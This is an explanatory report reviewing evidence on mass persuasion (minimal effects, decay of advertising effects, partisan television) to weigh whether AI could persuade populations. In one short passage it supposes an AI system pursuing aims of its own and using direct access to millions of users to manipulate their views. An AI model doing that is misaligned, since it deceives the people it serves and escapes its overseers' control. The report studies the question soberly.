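# Minimal Effects and Epistemic Vigilance as Reasons to Doubt AI Mass Persuasion

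## The skeptical argument and the terms it uses

Mass persuasion is the attempt to change what large numbers of people think or do by communicating with them. Examples include election campaigns, advertising and state propaganda. Social scientists have measured its effects for about eighty years and have mostly found small ones. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have disagreed about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will make these effects larger. Those who think it will point out that AI systems can write fluent messages at almost no cost, adapt them to the individual, and talk with millions of people at once. Skeptics reply that mass persuasion has nearly always failed, mainly for reasons other than the quality of the messages.

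The worry is common among people who know the technology well. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025), cites a survey of AI researchers in which 79 percent said they were significantly or extremely concerned about the manipulation of large-scale trends in public opinion. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists years-long personalized propaganda as one of four technologies that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Simon and Altay think such fears are overstated, at least for elections in democracies.

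### The argument, premise by premise

Skeptics rarely lay out their case as a formal argument, but it comes down to seven premises:

1. **Average effects are small.** People who received a campaign message or an advertisement differ little, in attitude or vote, from similar people who did not. The thesis of *minimal effects* is that mass communication and campaigns mostly reinforce existing views and convert few people.
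2. **Effects fade.** Much of the change that a message does produce disappears after the message ends. Researchers call this loss *decay*.
3. **Opposing messages offset each other.** In a contested election each side answers the other, so that even effective messages leave the balance roughly where it was.
4. **People check what they hear.** They consider who is speaking and whether the claim fits what they already know. Cognitive scientists call these checks *epistemic vigilance*.
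5. **People resist unwelcome conclusions.** They judge evidence partly by whether they like where it leads, a habit known as *motivated reasoning*.
6. **Earlier alarms proved exaggerated.** Radio, photo editing and data-driven advertising all raised fears of mass manipulation that later evidence did not bear out.
7. **AI faces the same limits.** An AI system has to persuade the same people, with the same habits of mind and the same few hours in the day.

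The conclusion is that AI will not persuade whole populations.

Most of the dispute is about the seventh premise, which depends on why past campaigns were weak. If they were weak because of how people evaluate messages, any messenger should be weak too. But they may have been weak because a rival always answered, or because a television spot cannot respond to a viewer's objection. In that case, we can infer much less from their record about a persuader who has no rival or who can answer objections.

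### Who makes the argument

Simon and Altay, who study news and misinformation, give the fullest version of the skeptical argument as it applies to politics. They sort fears about AI and elections into six groups: more misinformation, better misinformation, personalized messages, chatbots as a source of news, doubt about what is real, and close relationships between people and AI systems. Their answers rely repeatedly on a few facts about voters. Party loyalty often forms early in life and filters later information. Most people get their news from a handful of sources they trust. Attention is scarce, and AI lowers the cost of writing a message but not the cost of getting it in front of someone. Simon and Altay see no good reason to think that even AI companions would be exempt from these constraints.

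Part of the skeptics' evidence comes from the 2024 elections, which many commentators had expected AI to disrupt. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI-generated material made up less than one percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers examined on its platforms during those elections. Most American campaign teams used AI for chores such as drafting emails and managing events. *Don't Panic (Yet)* concludes that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on those elections but leaves room for subtler ones. This is a fair reading, but because AI persuasion was little used, the evidence cannot show how well it would work if a campaign used it heavily.

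Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research organisation CNRS, provides the psychological part of the argument. In his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) he argues that people are fairly good at deciding whom to trust, and that when they go wrong they more often trust too little than too much. He calls the checks they apply "open vigilance", because they are meant to let people accept useful information as well as reject bad information. In an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he said he did not think people should worry about AI making public debate worse. He added that he knows about misinformation but not much about language models, the systems behind chatbots. His main reason was that the internet already holds more articles on any subject than anyone will read, so a thousand more will find no readers.

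In the same interview, Mercier made a concession that bears on the seventh premise. He said that a brilliant philosopher such as Peter Singer would be far more persuasive if he could talk to each of his readers, because a book cannot answer every reader's counterarguments. Mercier doubted that anyone could do this at scale, since people do not have the time. His theory therefore implies that good arguments from a conversation partner can change minds, and that the obstacle to mass persuasion by chatbot is mostly people's lack of time and interest.

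The two lines of argument are not fully independent, because Simon, Altay and Mercier had already argued together in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about the quantity, quality and personalization of AI misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that people see so much more reliable content than misleading content that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it raises the appeal of reliable news to tip the balance. This calculation concerns falsehoods, so it doesn't apply to a persuader who selects only convenient true facts. The paper mentioned only in a footnote, as entirely speculative, the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with people at scale and then feed them misinformation. Two years later, Simon and Altay devoted a section to AI relationships.

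A different skeptical argument, made by the newsletter AI as Normal Technology in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, is that generative AI makes disinformation cheaper for bad actors without giving them new capabilities.

Newer experiments cast more doubt on the seventh premise. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* (2025) describes two, one on voters' preferences in the United States, Canada and Poland and one on British political issues. Simon replied in Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that deeply held political beliefs remain hard to shift and that AI's impact on elections will likely stay limited. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) starts from the skeptics' view that people are not gullible, but reports the finding in its title. Simon and Altay accept that conversations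 with language models can change opinions, but question whether people would have such conversations in the same way without being paid.

### What an effect of two points means

A *persuasion effect* is the average difference in attitude or vote between people who received a message and comparable people who did not. Suppose a campaign sends a leaflet to a randomly chosen half of 2,000 voters. If 50 percent of the recipients and 48 percent of the others vote for the campaign's candidate, the effect is 2 percentage points, or 20 extra votes for every 1,000 leaflets.

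The figure is a net change, so it could mean that twenty people moved towards the candidate and nobody moved away, or that fifty moved towards and thirty away. The candidate's lead among those thousand people grows by twenty votes if the twenty would otherwise have stayed at home, and by forty if they would have voted for the rival. If the leaflet reaches only a quarter of the electorate, the candidate's share of the whole electorate rises by about half a point.

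Many studies measure attitudes on a scale from 0 to 100 instead, and a shift of 2 points on such a scale is not a shift of 2 percent of votes. An average shift of 2 points could mean that everyone warmed to the candidate slightly, or that one person in ten moved by 20 points and the rest didn't move. A changed attitude also doesn't guarantee a changed vote. A voter whose rating of a candidate rises from 20 to 30 will probably still vote for the opponent, while a voter near the middle may switch after a much smaller change, and a third may agree with the whole message but not vote. Simon and Altay give the example of fact-checking corrections, which reliably reduce false beliefs but have a negligible influence on how people feel about a politician or intend to vote.

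Some researchers ask participants how persuasive they found a message. Simon and Altay point out that these ratings produce much larger numbers than comparing attitudes afterwards, partly because people give higher ratings to messages they already agree with. This report uses "persuasion effect" only for the result of comparing attitudes.

### Three different fears

Warnings about AI persuasion run together at least three outcomes, and the seven premises do not count equally against all of them.

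A small average effect can still decide a close election. If one candidate wins by 50.2 percent to 49.8, a switch by slightly more than 0.2 percent of voters reverses the result. The effect's decay over time also matters little if the persuader waits until the last days of the campaign. The skeptic therefore has to argue that the rival is doing the same thing, and that the voters who might still switch are hard to find and interest.

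Changing what most people believe is a far larger task. It requires big, lasting effects that point the same way, so the evidence on size and decay counts against the claim that AI can do it. Skeptics accept that mass opinion can change. Mercier notes that in most Western countries individuals, and not only new generations, have become more favorable to gay marriage over about forty years. He attributes this to a long public argument among family, friends and colleagues, though he admits nobody really knows how such changes happen. Simon and Altay observe that opinion can also move fast when trusted sources agree, as it did on the news that Queen Elizabeth II had died. They doubt that AI is trusted that much yet, and cite a survey in which 27 percent of people trusted generative AI for political news. They expect trust to grow as the systems become more accurate.

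We can learn almost nothing from average effects about the third fear, that AI might win a small but committed following. In a country with 50 million adults, one in a thousand is 50,000 people, enough for a sect or a violent movement. An ordinary experiment with a few thousand participants could not detect a shift of that size. To assess this fear, we need evidence about why people join such groups. Mercier argues that they join mainly for company and status, and that arguments about doctrine neither draw them in nor get them to leave. If he is right, AI-written pamphlets would recruit few people even in large numbers, though his argument is less reassuring about a chatbot that itself offers company.

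### Who is doing the persuading

The skeptical literature is mostly about election campaigns and propagandists. A campaign in a democracy has a rival with comparable means and must pay for access to voters, while a state that controls its media can block opponents from replying. Demand for persuasive AI extends well beyond politics. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum post, puts digital advertising at hundreds of billions of dollars a year and propaganda at tens of billions.

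AI companies are unusual in already having an audience. In an essay reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote about his own industry, saying that some AI companies are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users and could use their products to "brainwash" them. Simon and Altay say they cannot rule out manipulation by the companies themselves, but they expect the public to notice all but the subtlest attempts and regulators to step in.

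The persuader could also be an AI system pursuing aims that no operator gave it. Skeptics have written little about this case. Simon and Altay list four worries about close relationships with AI: greater persuasive power, the spread of errors and biases, capture by malicious actors, and flattery that reinforces existing views. None involves a system with its own goals. Such a system would face the same human audience as any other persuader, but it might have the company's direct access to users and not fear regulators as the company does.

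### Reception, acceptance and the kinds of evidence

John Zaller, an American political scientist, divided persuasion into two steps in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). *Reception* means that a person encounters a message and takes it in. *Acceptance* means that the person then agrees with it. A message has to pass both, so in simplified form

share persuaded = share who receive the message × share of those receivers who accept it.

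If 5 percent of the population ever discuss an issue with a chatbot, and it convinces 10 percent of them, it has convinced 0.5 percent of the population. Mercier's point about attention concerns reception, meaning whether people take in a message at all. Vigilance and motivated reasoning mainly affect acceptance, meaning whether people believe the message, although they can also reduce reception because people avoid messages they expect to dislike.

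Researchers use three main designs to measure persuasion, and each handles the two steps differently.

In a *field experiment*, researchers randomly assign a message in the setting where people normally meet it, such as by sending canvassers or leaflets to only some households before a real election. People can leave the door shut or throw the leaflet away, so the result reflects both reception and acceptance.

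In a *survey experiment*, researchers recruit participants, usually for pay, give them a message and ask them questions. The design is cheap and precise, and it lets researchers compare many versions of a message. But participants read messages they would have ignored at home (*forced exposure*), so the result is close to a pure measure of acceptance.

In a *natural experiment*, circumstance rather than a researcher determines who is exposed to something. For example, hills may block a television signal in one valley but not in the next, and researchers can then compare how people in the two valleys vote. The method can capture years of exposure, which no laboratory could arrange, but the comparison depends on the assumption that the valleys were otherwise alike.

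Comparing results across study designs causes confusion. If a chatbot moves paid participants by several points and a leaflet moves real households by almost nothing, some of the gap comes from the payment. A fair test requires showing both messages to the same kind of audience under the same conditions.

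## Small average effects of campaigns and advertising

The thesis of minimal effects goes back to a study of the 1940 American presidential election. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet of Columbia University interviewed about 600 residents of Erie County, Ohio, up to seven times between May and November. They reported in *The People's Choice* (1944) that about half had already settled on a party in May and stayed with it until election day. Only about 8 percent switched parties. The campaign mostly reminded people of loyalties tied to their religion, income and place of residence. Voters cited conversations as an influence more often than radio or newspapers.

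Joseph Klapper generalized such findings in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). After reviewing two decades of research, he concluded that mass media usually reinforce what audiences already think, because people choose what to read, interpret it to suit themselves and belong to groups that support their existing views. He allowed that media could convert people where these influences were absent. Spenkuch and Toniatti write in *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018) that Klapper's view dominated the field until the late 1980s and that later scholars often contradicted it. In 2008, Lance Bennett and Shanto Iyengar revived Klapper's view. They argued that persuasion would again become rare because people with hundreds of channels and the internet could pick news they agreed with or avoid politics altogether.

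### What the early studies could not measure

Todd Gitlin, a sociologist, objected in 1978 that this research defined media power too narrowly. The Erie County interviews could only detect changes of mind within six months. Over decades, newspapers and broadcasters may influence which political options seem respectable and which subjects never come up, without changing anyone's vote during a campaign. Gitlin also thought that reinforcement should count as an effect, since a government in power benefits greatly when people continue to think as they do. None of the experiments described below addresses this objection, because they all measure changes over days or months. It matters for AI systems that people consult daily for years, which could affect what their users take for granted without ever arguing for a candidate.

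In 1996, the political scientist John Zaller raised a statistical objection to findings of small effects. Researchers had mostly asked people how much news they followed and checked whether those who followed more changed their opinions more. But people report their own habits inaccurately, and random error in a measure of exposure shrinks the estimated effect. If half of the variation in the answers is error, the estimated effect is half the true one. Zaller also argued that both sides of a campaign might be moving many voters in opposite directions, leaving little net change for a survey to detect.

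Randomized experiments deal with both problems. The researcher knows who was assigned to get the message, and the rival's messages reach the treated and untreated groups alike. If campaigns had large effects that cancelled each other out, an experiment that added one side's message for half of the voters should show a large effect.

### Forty-nine field experiments

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, collected 40 earlier studies of campaign contact and advertising in American elections and added nine of their own. Most of the earlier studies were field experiments, and a few used natural experiments or similar designs. They covered mail, phone calls, canvassing, leaflets, and television and online advertisements.

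In general elections, the average effect of campaign contact within two months of election day was 0.13 percentage points of the vote. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that campaigns persuade one voter for every 800 they contact, and their most optimistic estimate is one in 175. They also heard of at least five more experiments that found no effects and had not been written up, so including unpublished work probably wouldn't raise the average.

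The average depends heavily on a single mail experiment from 2004, which carries nearly three quarters of the total weight when the published estimates are weighted by their precision. Without it, the average rises to about 0.4 points, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 1.2. This is still small, but it makes the estimate of zero look less precise.

The evidence on face-to-face contact was particularly thin. Eight earlier studies of personal contact close to an election found an average effect of minus 2 points, but the estimate was so noisy that an effect of plus 1 was also possible. Kalla and Broockman therefore worked with Working America, an organisation that canvasses door to door, during two elections in 2015 and the 2016 general election. Seven of their nine studies were randomized. The other two compared changes in opinion between voters whom canvassers had reached and those they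 had not.

The randomized studies began with an online survey on many subjects, so voters had little reason to connect it with a campaign. Canvassers then visited the respondents and delivered either a political message or an unrelated placebo message to those who answered the door. For the political message, the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter and which candidate the voter currently favored, then discussed the candidates' records on that issue. Later surveys compared the two groups. Everyone in the comparison had opened the door, and everyone in the treated group had received the message. In Zaller's terms, the researchers had ensured reception and were testing acceptance.

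In the experiments measured within two months of the 2016 election, the pooled effect was about −0.25 points, give or take 2 points. Combining the new studies with the older ones on personal contact gave an estimate of 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. Poor canvassing does not explain these results, since the same canvassers had raised support for their candidate by about 11 points in a 2015 mayoral primary in Philadelphia and raised turnout by nearly 2 points in North Carolina in 2016. Repeated canvassing does not explain them either, since the great majority of voters had received no other persuasive visit.

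So a live person who starts from the voter's own concerns can still fail to change a vote. This is evidence against the idea that old campaigns failed only because their messages went one way. But the canvassers followed a script and made one short visit, so the result is weaker evidence about a longer conversation in which the persuader answers every objection.

Kalla and Broockman found effects in general elections in two circumstances:

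- **An unusual candidate and a costly search for persuadable voters.** Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, a group that supported abortion rights used a survey to find voters who shared its view, many of whom wrongly thought that the Republican senator did too. Letters correcting this belief moved their votes by 3.9 points. In North Carolina in 2016, flyers tied the governor to an unpopular law on transgender people's use of bathrooms. Black voters responded well and white voters badly, so the canvassers dropped many white voters from their lists. A similar effort in Ohio, aimed at voters whom earlier tests had marked as persuadable, appeared to move the presidential vote by 2.75 points.
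- **Early contact with an immediate survey.** Contact more than two months before the election had an average effect of 2.1 points when researchers measured it straight away, but this faded before election day.

The evidence for both is weaker than for the general pattern. The authors warn that the successes close to election day may be flukes, and the interval for early contact just includes zero. They attribute the general pattern to party labels and months of news coverage, which leave a campaign little to add by the autumn. Ballot measures fit this explanation, because they carry no party label on the ballot and the average effect on them was 3.2 points, about 25 times the figure for general elections.

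### Is a small average hiding a large effect on some people?

Even if the average effect is small, some messages might work very well on the right audience. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested this in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020). In 29 weeks between March and November 2016, they showed new presidential campaign advertisements to a representative sample of Americans, while a control group watched a car insurance advertisement. The study covered 49 political advertisements, 59 experimental comparisons and 34,000 people.

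An advertisement moved the rating of its target candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, equal to about 1.2 points on a 0-100 scale. It moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Participants had to view the advertisement and answered questions immediately afterward, and both conditions should have made the measured effects larger.

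Effects also differed little between the kinds of advertisement, sponsor and audience that theories of persuasion single out:

| Comparison | Difference in effect on candidate rating (five-point scale) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Attack versus promotional advertisement | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Outside group versus campaign as sponsor | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Democrats versus Republicans as viewers | 0.04 | 0.04 |
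| Independents versus Republicans as viewers | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Battleground versus other states | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| General election versus primary | 0.12 | 0.07 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. When the researchers showed the same advertisement in different weeks, it worked about equally well each time.

But the paper's title is a little stronger than its statistics support. Coppock and colleagues ran four tests of whether all effects could be identical. For one of the tests on voting intention, the published article gave a probability value of 0.96, which would suggest almost perfect uniformity, but the correct value is 0.0961, according to the *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, which also notes that no conclusion of the paper changes. At the corrected value, the data fit identical effects poorly, and another of the four tests, on candidate ratings, rejected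 identical effects. The estimated spread of effects is more informative than the tests. True effects on voting intention had an estimated standard deviation of about 2 points across experiments, nearly three times the average effect. If that estimate is right, an advertisement one standard deviation above the average would gain 2.7 points.

These results make it unlikely that independents, or any other broad group in the table, are far easier to persuade than everyone else. On voting intention, for example, the data are consistent with independents responding about 5 points more than Republicans, but not 15 points more. However, the data cannot rule out a small, highly persuadable minority whose members share no trait that the researchers recorded. If an advertisement raised 1 percent of viewers' chance of voting for a candidate by 50 points, this would add only half a point to the average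 effect.

A vote is all or nothing, so any small average effect on votes must come from a persuadable minority. Campaigns have difficulty identifying those people beforehand. Working America had to run large field experiments to do it, and a persuader who learned a great deal about each individual might do it more cheaply. None of these 59 experiments tested such a persuader.

### Removing the advertisements

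*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026; working paper 2025) tested the effect of removing political advertisements, whereas most experiments add one message to an election already full of them. For the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Meta removed all political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen participants and replaced them with other advertisements. The study included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political advertisements a week, so the study tested a whole campaign's worth of social media advertising.

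Removing political advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarization, donations or trust in the election. Ratings of Donald Trump changed by at most 0.024 standard deviations. The researchers also tested removing only the advertisements that campaigns had aimed at people on uploaded lists, visitors to their websites or people who resembled either group. This seemed to raise Trump's net vote slightly, but the researchers attributed the result to chance, partly because removing all political advertisements had no such effect.

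The result for votes is less conclusive than it appears from the headline. Allcott and colleagues estimated from the Facebook data that the advertisements gained a party 2 net votes for every 100 of its own supporters who saw them, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. The study therefore does not rule out a gain of 4 votes per 100 people, which would be large in this field. Even so, gains among each party's own supporters would partly cancel out in the national result.

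The advertisements were also seldom meant to change minds. Campaigns showed them mainly to their own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer of them than decided voters did. Of the presidential advertisements that participants saw on Facebook, 46 percent were for fundraising and only 26 percent were for persuasion. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what social media advertising did in 2020, but weaker evidence about what it could do if campaigns used it to win over opponents.

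### Television and vote shares

Studies that compare neighboring counties in different television markets find that political advertising affects election results. American broadcasters serve fixed groups of counties, and campaigns buy airtime for a whole group at once. Two neighboring rural counties in the same state may therefore receive very different numbers of political advertisements if one belongs to a distant city's market.

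Spenkuch and Toniatti compared such neighbors in the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. Where the average person saw about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's lead was about half a percentage point larger. Total turnout hardly changed.

Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, extended the comparison to more than 4,500 contests between 2000 and 2018. An advantage of 100 airings in the last two months raised a presidential candidate's vote share by about 0.02 percentage points. The same advantage raised vote share by roughly 0.05 points in a Senate race, 0.09 in a House race and 0.35 in a race for state treasurer, an office whose candidates few voters know. Even a swing from far behind to far ahead in presidential advertising raised vote share by only about half a point.

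These results are compatible with experiments that find no effect. If 22 advertisements widen a lead by half a point, each one adds about 0.02 points to the lead, or 0.01 to the candidate's share of the vote. No field experiment could detect an effect that small. The interval around Kalla and Broockman's average reaches up to 0.55, about 50 times as much. Their estimate of zero therefore rules out a large effect from a single message, but not tiny effects that add up over a large campaign.

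Researchers disagree about whether television advertising changes minds. Spenkuch and Toniatti used the voting records of millions of registered voters and found that when one party had an advertising advantage, turnout among its supporters rose relative to turnout among the other party's. This could explain much of advertising's effect without anyone changing preference. Sides and colleagues found no consistent link between advertising and the relative turnout of the two parties. They also found that advertisements for one office did little for the party's candidates for other offices on the same ballot, who should have benefited if the advertisements had brought extra partisans to the polls. This is fairly good evidence that advertising persuades voters in less prominent races. The question is still open for presidential elections, where the effect is smallest.

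### What campaigns learn by testing

Campaigns can choose advertisements that are more persuasive than average. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) draws on the complete archive of tests that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 on Swayable, a commercial platform for survey experiments. The archive held 146 experiments on 617 advertisements by 51 campaigns, with more than 500,000 respondents. Because it included failures as well as successes, selective publication could not bias the results.

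The advertisements differed in persuasiveness by small but meaningful amounts. Common theories of what makes an advertisement work were poor predictors of which ones persuaded best, and a theory that helped in one context often didn't help in another, so a campaign could find its best advertisement only by testing. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that testing increases the influence of money in elections, because it most helps campaigns that can afford to show their best advertisement to many people.

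A language model can write a thousand versions of an advertisement, but if nobody can predict which will persuade, the extra versions help little without an audience to test them on. A company whose chatbot already talks with millions of people has such an audience, and could run tests continuously at a scale no campaign could match. Still, the evidence comes from survey experiments that required participants to see the advertisements, and choosing the best of many similar advertisements may raise an effect from 1 point to 2 or 3, rather than 20.

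### When a small effect decides an election

Suppose that 5 million people vote in a state and that a campaign reaches 2 million of them, or 40 percent. The number of votes gained is

votes gained = electorate × share reached × persuasion effect.

If each vote gained comes from the rival, the lead changes by twice the number of votes gained. The table applies average effects from the studies above, on the assumption that the effects last until election day and the rival does not respond.

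| Effect on those reached | Votes gained | Change in the lead | Change as a share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 points (Kalla and Broockman, general elections) | 2,600 | 5,200 | 0.1 points |
| 0.55 points (top of the same interval) | 11,000 | 22,000 | 0.4 points |
| 0.7 points (Coppock and colleagues, one advertisement) | 14,000 | 28,000 | 0.6 points |
| 3.2 points (Kalla and Broockman, ballot measures) | 64,000 | 128,000 | 2.6 points |

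We can also ask how large an effect a losing campaign would need:

effect needed = rival's lead ÷ (2 × share reached).

If a campaign reaches 40 percent of voters, a candidate who would otherwise lose by 0.4 points needs an average effect of slightly more than 0.5 points among the people reached. That is within the uncertainty of almost every study in this section. To overcome a 4-point deficit, the effect would have to be more than 5 points, which is larger than any of the averages. If the campaign reached everyone, the required effect would fall to just over 2 points, about three times the average for a presidential advertisement.

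Small advertising effects can still decide a close election. Sides and colleagues put the cost of gaining a vote through television advertising at about $365 in a presidential race, $200 in a Senate race and $125 in a race for governor. By their estimate, a $10 million spending advantage in one state could bring a presidential candidate about 27,000 votes, enough to have tipped Michigan or Wisconsin in 2016. In *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), a Yale University press release, Coppock likewise described the effects he found as small but capable of deciding a close election.

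The same averages are a much larger obstacle to changing public opinion as a whole. Raising support for a policy from 40 to 60 percent takes a net gain of 20 points. At 0.7 points per advertisement, a persuader would have to show everyone about 29 advertisements, each as effective as the first, and none of the gains could wear off.

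## How persuasion fades and how repeated exposure adds up

Most of the support a political advertisement wins wears off, usually within days. The cleanest evidence comes from Texas, where Governor Rick Perry let political scientists run an experiment during his 2006 re-election campaign. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports the experiment, which randomized when his television advertisements would start in each of 18 media markets and how often they would run. Interviewers telephoned about 1,000 registered voters a day to ask whom they supported, without mentioning the advertisements.

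Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher, on average, in weeks when the advertisements aired, according to J-PAL's summary of the study, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*. A week later the effect was −0.17 points, effectively zero. The heaviest schedule that Gerber and colleagues assigned was enough for the average household to see an advertisement about ten times a week. An effect of nearly 5 points is large for this field, but it came in January, ten months before the general election, so it fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that early contact works at first but its effect then fades.

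In *How Quickly We Forget*, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) estimated how quickly the effects of advertisements fade in ordinary campaigns. They matched interviews with about 12,000 people before the 2000 presidential election to the advertisements shown in each person's media market up to the day of the interview. Per viewing, advertisements from that day had 38 times as much effect as those from the previous six weeks. The effect fell by half about every four days. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, it fell by half every one or two days, and Hill and colleagues found no sign that any of the effect lasted.

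The four-day figure is uncertain because it depends on the formula the researchers fit to the data. The half-life is 11 days with a formula in which the effect shrinks by the same share every day, and two days with one in which decay starts fast and then slows. The data favor fast decay that slows down. Between 5 and 10 percent of a presidential advertisement's effect remained after six weeks.

The paper is less reliable on the size of the effects. It implies that a candidate gains 2.9 points over six weeks if voters see two of that candidate's advertisements a day and one of the rival's. That is about six times the gain that Spenkuch and Toniatti's comparison of neighboring counties would suggest.

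Hill and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing two ways of forming an opinion. Some people judge each message as it arrives and keep that judgment after they forget the message. Most people give political advertising little thought, so when a pollster asks for their opinion, they put one together from whatever they remember, and that opinion lasts only as long as the memory. The theory implies that a message's effect will last longer if the message makes people think, and laboratory studies have often produced more durable change by, for example, having participants write out their reactions.

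Short-lived opinions still affect elections. In county voting returns from 2000, advertisements shown the day before the election had about 28 times as much effect as earlier ones, so people evidently voted on opinions they might not have held a week later. Early spending can be almost worthless. Meg Whitman spent $140 million on her 2010 campaign for governor of California, against Jerry Brown's $25 million, and led until mid-September. She fell behind once Brown began to advertise, and she lost the election.

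### A simple model of accumulation

A persuader who keeps talking can replace what wears off. Suppose that each exposure adds an effect *e*, and that a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives until the next exposure. The total after *n* exposures is

total = e + er + er² + … + erⁿ⁻¹ = e(1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r).

As *n* grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches e ÷ (1 − r). With an effect of 2 points per exposure, the total develops as follows:

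| Number of exposures | Total if half survives (r = 0.5) | Total if nine tenths survive (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 13.0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| No limit | 4 | 20 |

Repeating the same message can thus add up to an effect of 4 points or 20, depending on *r*, the share of the effect that remains when the next message arrives. That share depends on how fast the effect fades and how often the persuader sends a message. If the half-life is four days, *r* is 0.5 for a message every four days and about 0.9 for a message every 15 hours.

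The model assumes that effects add up without limit, which is doubtful. The people who are easiest to convince tend to change their minds first, and the tenth message often repeats the arguments of the first nine. We can add a ceiling *M*, the largest share of people who could ever come round. If each message wins over a constant fraction of those whom the persuader could still win, the total approaches

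limit = e ÷ (1 − r + re/M).

With a ceiling of 10 points, the first message still adds 2 points, but the limit falls from 20 points to about 7 for r = 0.9 and from 4 to 3.3 for r = 0.5. The ceiling therefore lowers the limit more when persuasion fades slowly.

Experiments have not settled how much the effects of repeated exposure add up. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) gave people either one article on marijuana legalization or two, a week apart, with a Fox News or MSNBC slant. Two articles had no detectably larger effect than one, but the estimate was so imprecise that two Fox articles could have had more than five times the effect of one, or a large effect in the opposite direction. Baum and colleagues calculated that even a pared-down version of the experiment would need about 12,000 participants if the second article worked as well as the first, and more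 if it worked less well. Few research budgets can cover that many participants, so most of the evidence on accumulation comes from people who watched partisan television for years.

### Years of partisan television

Fox News, a conservative American cable channel, started in October 1996, and cable companies added it in some towns years before others. *The Fox News Effect* (2007), by Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, compared towns that had the channel by 2000 with similar towns that didn't. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with Fox News. Only a minority of people in those towns watched it, so the effect on viewers must have been larger. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that the channel persuaded 3 to 28 percent of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how much someone had to watch to count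 as a viewer.

People watch a channel more if it has a low number on their cable system. Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu, in *Bias in Cable News* (2017), used this to estimate how Fox News affected voting. Where its channel number led people to watch Fox News for an extra 2.5 minutes a week on average, the Republican vote share was 0.3 points higher. They then built a statistical model of how viewers choose channels and how watching changes their views. According to the model, Fox News added 0.46 points to the Republican presidential vote in 2000, 3.59 points in 2004 and 6.34 points in 2008.

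The figure for 2008 would be very large by the standards of campaign research, but it rests on many assumptions about how viewers behave. The growth also doesn't prove that effects accumulated within individual viewers, because the channel's audience grew and its coverage moved to the right over the same years. PsyPost's *Fox News exposure linked to Republican gains in elections over two decades* describes a later study that also found effects that grew over time. Republican candidates for the Senate, the House and governor gained between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the office and the year.

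In the early 1980s, Silvio Berlusconi's private television network reached some Italian towns several years before others, depending on where its signal was strong enough. It broadcast entertainment and had no news programmes until 1991. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei, 2019) found that people in towns with early access were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party when he first ran for office in 1994. The difference was about one percentage point and lasted for five elections, although the whole country had long been able to watch his channels by 1994.

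The accumulation model does not describe this well, since early viewers had received no political messages to accumulate. Durante and colleagues propose that people who grew up with light entertainment became less interested in public affairs and more open to Berlusconi's simple rhetoric. Older viewers seem to have grown attached to his channels and later watched their news too. Both explanations are closer to Todd Gitlin's objection that media can change people without presenting arguments. They also suggest that a persuader may benefit from being a familiar part of daily life before trying to persuade anyone.

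### Why these studies find more than single-message trials

The most obvious reason is the dose, since a trial of one advertisement tests 30 seconds of viewing, while a regular viewer may watch a partisan channel for two hours a day. Regular viewers also watch every evening, so the effect has little time to fade. The channel's editors decide which subjects viewers hear about, whereas an advertisement competes with what viewers have already learned from the news. Viewers also talk to their neighbors, so a comparison of towns can include people who picked up an opinion without watching, whom an experiment on individuals usually misses.

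But natural experiments are easier to get wrong than randomized ones. If cable companies had added Fox News first in places that were already turning Republican, the channel would appear to have caused a shift that was happening anyway. DellaVigna and Kaplan found no such pattern once they allowed for differences between the towns, and Martin and Yurukoglu found that the channel's number in an area was largely unrelated to the kind of people who lived there. These checks make this kind of error less likely, but random assignment would guard against it better.

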